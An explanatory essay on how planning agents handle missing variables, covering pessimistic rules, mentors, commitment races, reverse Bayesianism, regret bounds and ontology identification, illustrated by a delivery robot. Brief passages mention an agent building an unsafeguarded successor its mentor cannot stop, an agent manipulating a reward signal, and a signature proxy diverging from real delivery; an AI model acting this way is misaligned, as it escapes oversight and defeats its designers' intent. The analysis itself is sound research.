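Suppose the delivery robot can take a parcel along a corridor, across the lobby or around the outside of the building. Its model assigns these routes values of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.1. Yesterday the robot skidded in the corridor when its model had predicted it would stop, although the corridor looks the same as always. This morning the lobby floor has a shine that the robot has never seen.

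| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | Corridor | It has the highest value in the model. |
| Avoid past failures | Lobby | The model has never failed there. |
| Avoid unfamiliar features | Corridor | It looks familiar, but the lobby doesn't. |
| Plan for the worst plausible model | Outside | Its worst case is the best of the three. |
| Ask when the situation is unfamiliar | Ask the caretaker | The robot has no advice for a morning like this. |

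For the pessimistic rule, suppose crossing the lobby is worth only −0.4 in one of the selected models and the corridor is worth only −0.4 in another. Either route could turn out badly, while the outside route is worth 0.1 in every model.

The best choice depends on facts the robot doesn't have. The shine could be harmless polish while a leak has made the corridor slippery, or it could be water while yesterday's skid was an accident. A burst pipe might also have made both slippery. If the three explanations are equally likely, the lobby is worth 0 on average, the corridor 0.02 and the outside route 0.1. Asking a caretaker who knows the answer would raise the average to 0.58, so the robot should ask unless doing so loses more than 0.48. But if nothing is wrong with either route, going outside wastes 0.75.

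The robot can weigh these options only because it recorded a skid and a shine on the floor. If it had never skidded and the wet floor looked dry, neither the rule about past failures nor the two rules about unfamiliar situations would change its plan. Only a pessimistic robot that already considered hidden causes of slipping would still go outside, and it would have to do so every day.

### Can an agent be too cautious?

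An agent that always plans for the worst may never do anything useful. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent ignores the least probable models and learns from its mentor so that, if their assumptions hold, it can't become permanently paralysed.

Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent blocks good surprises as well as bad ones. If an achievement is beyond all of its mentors, the agent may avoid it because it would be new. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if someone can establish that they are safe. This moves part of the problem to the mentors, who may also be unaware of the variables the agent is missing.

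Stopping can also do harm. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without a mentor that can either act or abstain, and they assume that abstaining always has a reward of zero. This is reasonable for a robot that hasn't left its charging station, but not for a car on a motorway or a robot carrying urgent medicine. If waiting has a reward of −0.6 and the worst-case reward for crossing is −0.4, a pessimistic robot should cross. But this works only if its model includes the harm from waiting, which may be missing too.

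One response is to give the agent a safe action for each situation, such as pulling over, instead of a general instruction to stop. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, mentors provide these actions. They only need to know something safe to do and don't have to recognise every danger. But a mentor may take over too late. For example, the agent might already have built a successor without these safeguards, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

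Perhaps the most serious objection to caution is that a cautious agent never collects the data that would show what is wrong with its model. If the robot always takes the detour, it can't find out whether the shine on the lobby floor was only polish. CMAX also gives the robot no reason to return to the corridor and check whether a leak has dried.

A safe agent has to remain ignorant of some things. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a 2021 proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in any environment must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including ones that destroy it. Mentors can reduce this ignorance by exploring for the agent. When the caretaker steers the robot across the shiny floor, the robot learns as much from the result as if it had chosen to cross.

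An agent without a mentor can experiment where mistakes would do limited harm. Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, and that the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance from it. A mistake in a nearby situation can therefore be only moderately bad. Their agent abstains in distant situations. In closer ones, it acts when it is unsure and stops only after results show that acting there is harmful.

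They prove that the average loss per step, compared with always making the right choice, falls to zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. They also show that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first situation it meets can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is too unfamiliar, no algorithm can both avoid disaster and discover whether acting would have been worthwhile.

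The delivery robot could apply the same idea by crossing the shiny floor without a parcel, provided a slip wouldn't damage it or hurt anyone. If it starts out thinking that success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely, three successful crossings in a row make the higher rate 27 times as likely as the lower one. It still has to assume that the floor will be equally safe when it carries a parcel, and that nobody mops it in the meantime.

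### Postponing binding commitments

Some actions, such as signing a contract or making a credible threat, are meant to irreversibly limit what an agent can do later. This is a problem if the agent then thinks of something that would have changed its mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies this problem with a version of the game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can swerve or keep going.

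Alice's opponent can predict her policy perfectly and moves first. If Alice commits to daring whatever happens, the opponent foresees this and swerves, and Alice gets 0. If she would swerve in response to a dare, the opponent dares and she gets −1. She would get −10 from a crash. As long as Alice has thought only of this kind of opponent, committing to dare seems best.

Now suppose some opponents dare regardless of what Alice will do. If she faces one with probability p, a commitment to always dare is worth −10p on average, while a policy of swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. Always daring is therefore worse if p is greater than 0.1. At p = 0.3, for example, it is worth −3 on average. But if Alice hadn't thought of such opponents when she made the commitment, she couldn't have taken this into account.

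The Center on Long-Term Risk calls an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its original plan after becoming aware of a new possibility. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then adopts the best policy still available under that probability. For example, in a game of Chicken, an open-minded Alice who settles on a probability of 0.3 swerves when she sees her opponent dare.

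This leaves her open to exploitation. The predicting opponent can foresee that a dare will make Alice think of a reckless opponent and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that no policy can always avoid this exploitation and also be the best by the agent's new standard. It considers exploitation the smaller problem. In this example, open-mindedness lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against a predicting opponent but raises it by 9 against a reckless one.

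An agent has reason to delay its commitments because the earliest ones rest on the least thought. But competition gives it a reason to hurry, since the first player to commit can force the others to give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that such a race could lead early AI systems to bind themselves before they have considered, for example, the different ideas of fairness their opponents might hold. Waiting is therefore most valuable when the agent is likely to learn something important soon and no rival is about to commit first. If the agent can't wait, it could make the commitment expire after a fixed time, though an opponent might then wait for it to expire.

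## What happens to an agent's beliefs and goals when its model gains a variable?

When Alice first thinks of reckless opponents, she can't use Bayes' rule to work out how probable they are, because it only moves probability between possibilities she has already considered. The delivery robot has the same problem once a caretaker has told it about wet floors. It has to decide how much probability to give the new possibility and which old ones to take it from. It may also have to work out what its goal now refers to, since its designers wrote the goal in terms of the old variables.

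### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that a new possibility should take probability from the old ones in proportion. Suppose the robot has just slipped and considers three explanations: a heavy load (0.5), too much speed (0.3) and worn tyres (0.2). It then learns that floors can be wet and gives this explanation a probability of 0.1. The old explanations share the remaining 0.9 in the same proportions as before, which gives 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. For any two incompatible possibilities A and B that the agent already took seriously, the rule requires

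new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

This reverses an ordinary Bayesian update. If the robot later ruled out a wet floor, Bayes' rule would return its probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The rule would allow 0.01 or 0.6 just as well as 0.1. Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and who already give such discoveries a probability and a value. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes similar proposals by philosophers to set aside some probability for a "catch-all" such as "none of the above". A robot that had reserved 0.1 for "something else" could give part of that reserve to wet floors. But it would have trouble updating the reserve on evidence, because it can't say how probable a slip is if the cause is something it has never thought of.

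Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the rule so that a discovery can also rule out something the agent used to consider possible.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow. In an expansion, the agent learns that its list of alternatives was incomplete, as when it adds wet floors to its explanations for a slip. In a refinement, it splits possibilities it already had. Adding wetness to the robot's state is a refinement, because it divides each combination of position, speed and load into a wet and a dry version. If the robot used to give a slip a probability of 0.4, it might now give 0.05 to a slip on a dry floor and 0.35 to a slip on a wet one. The total is still 0.4, as the rule requires. Innes and Lascarides's agent also keeps its old ratios between the probabilities of possible sets of causes.

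### Discoveries that should change the ratios

Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in limited settings but deny that rationality always requires it. In one of their examples, you are deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing which film is on. It could be in French or German, and it could be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realise that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you start out thinking that thrillers and comedies are equally likely. You now think the film is 80% likely to be easy, and that 70% of easy films but only 20% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller becomes

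0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

You have only split your old possibilities, but the ratio of thrillers to comedies has changed from 1:1 to 3:2.

Their other examples are expansions. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of special relativity. When physicists became aware of it and accepted it, they changed their minds about whether a moving observer would measure a different speed of light. In another example, someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house may become convinced that the two are having an affair, then become less sure when another friend suggests that they might be planning a surprise party.

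Defenders of the rule could reply that the cinema-goer reasoned badly and should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the cinema-goer could not have made that inference without the idea that films differ in difficulty. Defenders could also reply that "the film is a thriller" becomes a different proposition when awareness grows, so the rule doesn't apply to it. This would save the rule, but the rule would then constrain very little.

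A third reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility and keeps its old ratios, then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, which makes it an odd, spontaneous kind of learning. They may be right about the cinema, but the objection is weaker for an agent that has kept its records. On the floor that usually stays wet or dry from one crossing to the next, learning about wetness should raise the robot's probability of a second slip in a row from 0.4 to 0.58. If the robot kept its old probabilities for good, adding the variable would have been pointless. It could instead keep them at first, then revise them using its stored crossings, which contain evidence it previously couldn't use. For such an agent, reverse Bayesianism seems reasonable as a starting point but not as a permanent rule.

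### Two cases with the same form

Steele and Stefánsson also proposed a restricted version of the rule, in which the ratio of two possibilities' probabilities must stay the same only if the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. The discovery is irrelevant if both possibilities are incompatible with the new one, or if the new one doesn't favour either. Mahtani argues in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) that no such restriction can work, because two cases with the same logical form call for different answers.

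In one case, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be either of them. Then you realize there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives numbers that fit Mahtani's judgments about these cases.

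| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

If the original rule applied to every pair of possibilities, it would fail in both cases. Before the discovery, "the landlord is singing", "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" were equally likely. Keeping all three equal would give zero probability to another tenant singing. The restricted rule gives the right answer for the singer, since it keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely and lets the probability that a tenant is singing rise. But it also keeps heads and the lion equally likely, so learning about Stonehenge would lower the probability that a fair coin lands heads.

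Mahtani concludes that the answer depends on attitudes people have towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time guest in what looks like communal accommodation would be only mildly surprised to hear another tenant, but a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant before, so their conscious beliefs can't explain the difference. Mahtani doesn't extend this account to radically new concepts, where people may have no earlier attitude.

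Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by separating the change in what the agent is aware of from the change in its beliefs. Roussos argues from Mahtani's cases that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for how beliefs change.

Some artificial agents may have attitudes like the ones Mahtani describes. A language model could probably estimate how often lobby floors are wet if someone asked, even if the possibility had never come up while it was steering the robot. The delivery robot's own model contains no such estimate, but its causal graph might help. The engraving on a coin doesn't affect how the coin lands, so the robot can add a variable for whether the coin shows Stonehenge without changing the probability of heads. Another tenant could be the person singing in the shower, so adding that tenant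 should change the probabilities of who is singing. The robot would therefore get both cases right if it kept every mechanism that the new variable doesn't affect. But an agent can only do this if it knows where the variable belongs in the graph, which is often what it is trying to find out.

### Valuing a state that nobody listed

An agent that plans also needs to estimate how good a new situation is. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that knows only some of the states in its environment and sometimes arrives in one it had never conceived of. The agent initially gives the new state the average value of the known ones. If the robot knows three places worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and finds itself in a fourth, it first values the fourth at 0.5. On its first visit, it takes the action with the highest average value across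 the known places. After that, it revises its estimates from experience.

The agent learns with an existing method that keeps an optimistic estimate of every value, so it keeps trying an action until the results show that another is better. This works only if the estimates are not too low. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state. The average is then a high enough estimate for a new state, but a lower number might not be. For example, if every step earned a reward of 1 in every state, all states would be equally valuable, and 90% of the average would be an underestimate.

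They prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and the agent makes T attempts of H steps each, always starting from the same place. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

The first two terms also apply to an agent that knows every state from the start, so the third is the extra loss caused by unawareness. No term grows faster than √T, so the average loss per attempt approaches zero.

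Zhu and colleagues conclude that an agent can discover unknown states with an acceptable increase in regret, but their bound supports this only weakly. The bound's third term is no larger than the first when the number of actions is at least H × S. With 10 steps and 100 states, that means at least 1,000 actions, and with only four actions the third term is about 16 times as large as the first. The proof also contains a constant factor of e¹⁶⁷, or about 10⁷², so the bound describes how regret grows in the very long run but gives no useful guarantee for a run of realistic length. They report no experiments to show how the agent performs in practice.

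Another assumption is that any action can lead from any state to any other with some minimum probability. This assumption is used to guarantee that the agent finds every state within √T attempts. For 10,000 attempts of 10 steps each and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the minimum is about 0.4% per step for each state. Few real environments meet this condition. For example, no action can take the robot from the lobby to the roof in one step.

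Because the agent always recognises a new state on arrival, it can add states to its list but never split an existing one. It would mistake a wet floor that looked dry for a familiar state and keep averaging over wet and dry floors. Treating new states as average is also the opposite of the pessimism described earlier. The homeland condition allows new states to be disastrous, but the agent would still start by treating them as average and might return to learn more. This is acceptable only because every attempt starts afresh.

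### Goals written in the old terms

Designers can state an agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's model. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as basic objects, the utility function may have nothing to apply to.

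A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and an agent with goals defined only by a signal may manipulate it. The alternative is to translate the old utility function into the new model.

De Blanc's translation is a table φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for every old state it might correspond to. The value of a new state s′ is then

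new utility(s′) = Σₛ φ(s | s′) × old utility(s)

To find φ, the method also needs a table φ⁻¹ that translates from old states to new ones. It searches for the pair of tables that best allows each model to stand in for the other:

1. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. It should match what the new model predicts for the same action.
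2. Do the same in the other direction, starting from an old state.
3. Check that each state and its translation lead to similar sensor readings.
4. Add up the mismatches over all states and actions, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences, and adjust both tables to make the total as small as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation de Blanc found matches the two ends with the old ends, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. The middle square corresponds to the old second or third square with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square 0, as most people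 would expect.

The fit is far from perfect. Suppose the agent moves right from the middle of the new model's five squares. In the new model, it will certainly be in the fourth square. In the old model, the same move takes it from the second or third square to the third or fourth. Translating that result back into the new model gives a probability of 0.14 to the middle square, 0.36 to the fourth and 0.50 to the right end.

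The translation would give a stranger answer if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. The fourth of the five squares would now be worth 1, and the middle one about 0.5. A designer might accept either square as the goal, or both equally, but it is hard to see why anyone would want the middle one to be worth half as much.

The method may also have no unique answer. De Blanc's program started from random tables, improved them in small steps and reached several different solutions, of which the one above was the best from ten runs. Even an ideal search would leave some cases unresolved. Suppose a chute drops parcels at random into one of two boxes that look and behave alike, and only one belongs to the recipient. Swapping the boxes in the translation leaves the total mismatch unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which new box the goal refers to. People may care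 about differences that don't affect predictions, such as who owns a box, but the method doesn't use them.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same, so it wouldn't cover a robot that receives a new moisture sensor.

### Diamonds and signatures

In de Blanc's example, the programmer at least knows what each state of the first model means. Eliezer Yudkowsky's ontology identification problem concerns agents that learn their own models, so nobody knows in advance how those models will represent the things the goal is about. The standard example is an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers might define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. This works while the agent's model contains carbon atoms as basic objects. If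 the agent later models the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, it needs a way to recognise which arrangements of these are carbon atoms.

If its goal isn't translated into the new model, the agent may keep acting on the old one. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of the new model, in which nothing counts as carbon under its utility function, and therefore nothing counts as diamond. A plan that would really produce a tonne of diamond then scores zero. Another plan would produce a kilogram, but only if atoms turned out to be indivisible after all. It scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the agent chooses it, despite being almost certain that the theory it relies on is false.

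In a 2020 forum post, Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for a less dramatic and probably more common problem. The features that define an agent's goal may occur together in familiar situations but not in new ones. Armstrong wants the agent to notice when this happens and then act cautiously or ask for guidance, instead of continuing to pursue just one of the features.

Suppose the delivery robot counts a parcel as delivered when someone signs its screen. In training, a signature always meant that the recipient had the parcel. Then a building installs a system that signs automatically when the robot drops a parcel in a locker, whether or not anyone collects it. "Signed" and "received" are no longer interchangeable, so the robot's designers have to say which one they meant. The CoinRun agents described earlier had the same problem when the coin was no longer at the right-hand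 end of the level.

### Which changes set off an alarm?

Adding a single variable like wetness is the mild case for both beliefs and goals. Without it, the robot predicts less accurately than it could, and the tests for gaps can reveal this if wetness affects what the robot observes. After adding it, the robot can still map each new state to exactly one old state by ignoring wetness. A parcel counts as delivered whether the floor is wet or dry, so the old goal remains well defined. But the goal may be incomplete, because it gives the robot no reason to avoid carrying water onto stairs where people could slip.

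Replacing the whole set of concepts is different, because the new model may predict everything better than the old one did. History tests, predictive checks and novelty detectors all look for failed predictions, so an agent that moved from classical to quantum physics would pass them more easily than before, even if its goal had lost its meaning. Accurate prediction also does not show that an agent has the right concepts, since some of the successful programs in UNSATZ had too many or too few latent states.

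Whether the robot in the signature example notices the change depends on what it records. If it records both the signature and whether a person takes the parcel, it will encounter a combination that never occurred in training. With 5% of parcels left in lockers, the first exception should come after about 20 deliveries, and a novelty detector that looks at combinations of features could flag it. If the robot records only signatures, it will notice at most that they have become more reliable.

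To protect its goal, an agent therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on prediction error. It could keep its old model and measure how well the new states translate into it. In the corridor, four of the five new squares each correspond almost certainly to one old square, while the middle one is split evenly between two. The split is harmless if the goal is the right-hand end, because both old squares are worth 0, but it matters if the goal is the third of the four old squares, because then one candidate is worth 1 and the other 0. The agent could ask for help whenever a plan leads to a state whose possible translations differ in value. It could also search for several translations that fit about equally well and compare the values they give to its plan. De Blanc's multiple solutions would be useful here.

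Neither check would detect a wrong translation if the agent was confident in it. For example, a robot that had always treated signatures as deliveries would confidently translate the locker into the old model.

### Do good abstractions survive?

John Wentworth and others have argued that this problem may be less serious than it looks, because many useful concepts are "natural abstractions" that any good model of the world will contain in some form. Temperature, for example, remained a useful concept when physicists stopped treating heat as a fluid and began treating it as the motion of particles, and thermometers in different parts of a well-mixed room still give the same reading.

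*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as the views from cameras at either end of the lobby. The old model has a variable for wetness, which the robot can read from either camera alone because each shows the shine. The new model has different variables, but once their values are known, neither view provides any further information about the other. By the theorem, the new variables must then determine wetness.

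Once the new variables have fixed values, the two cameras' views are independent, and so are the wetness readings taken from them. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. The new variables therefore determine wetness, so the robot could calculate it in the new model and keep any goal that mentions it.

This is a reason for optimism about concepts that leave clear traces in many places, but it is a much weaker one for the variables an agent is most likely to be missing. If the robot can't see the floor, a single slip or success doesn't settle whether the floor is wet. Other crossings don't help either if the floor's wetness on each crossing is independent of its wetness on the others. A later model could then predict equally well without a variable for wetness.

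The theorem also compares models that make the same predictions. But an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better, and the improvement may show that two readings don't always agree, as when a signature no longer means that someone has the parcel. Chemists once thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. It seemed to explain several kinds of observation at once, but it has no counterpart in modern chemistry.

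Even if every useful concept survived, the agent would still need to know which one its goal refers to. In CoinRun, a good model would contain both the coin and the right-hand wall, because both are clear, stable features of the game, but training gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. It is also unclear whether the things people most want from an agent, such as their comfort or the fairness of a deal, can be inferred from several parts of the world as reliably as a temperature can.
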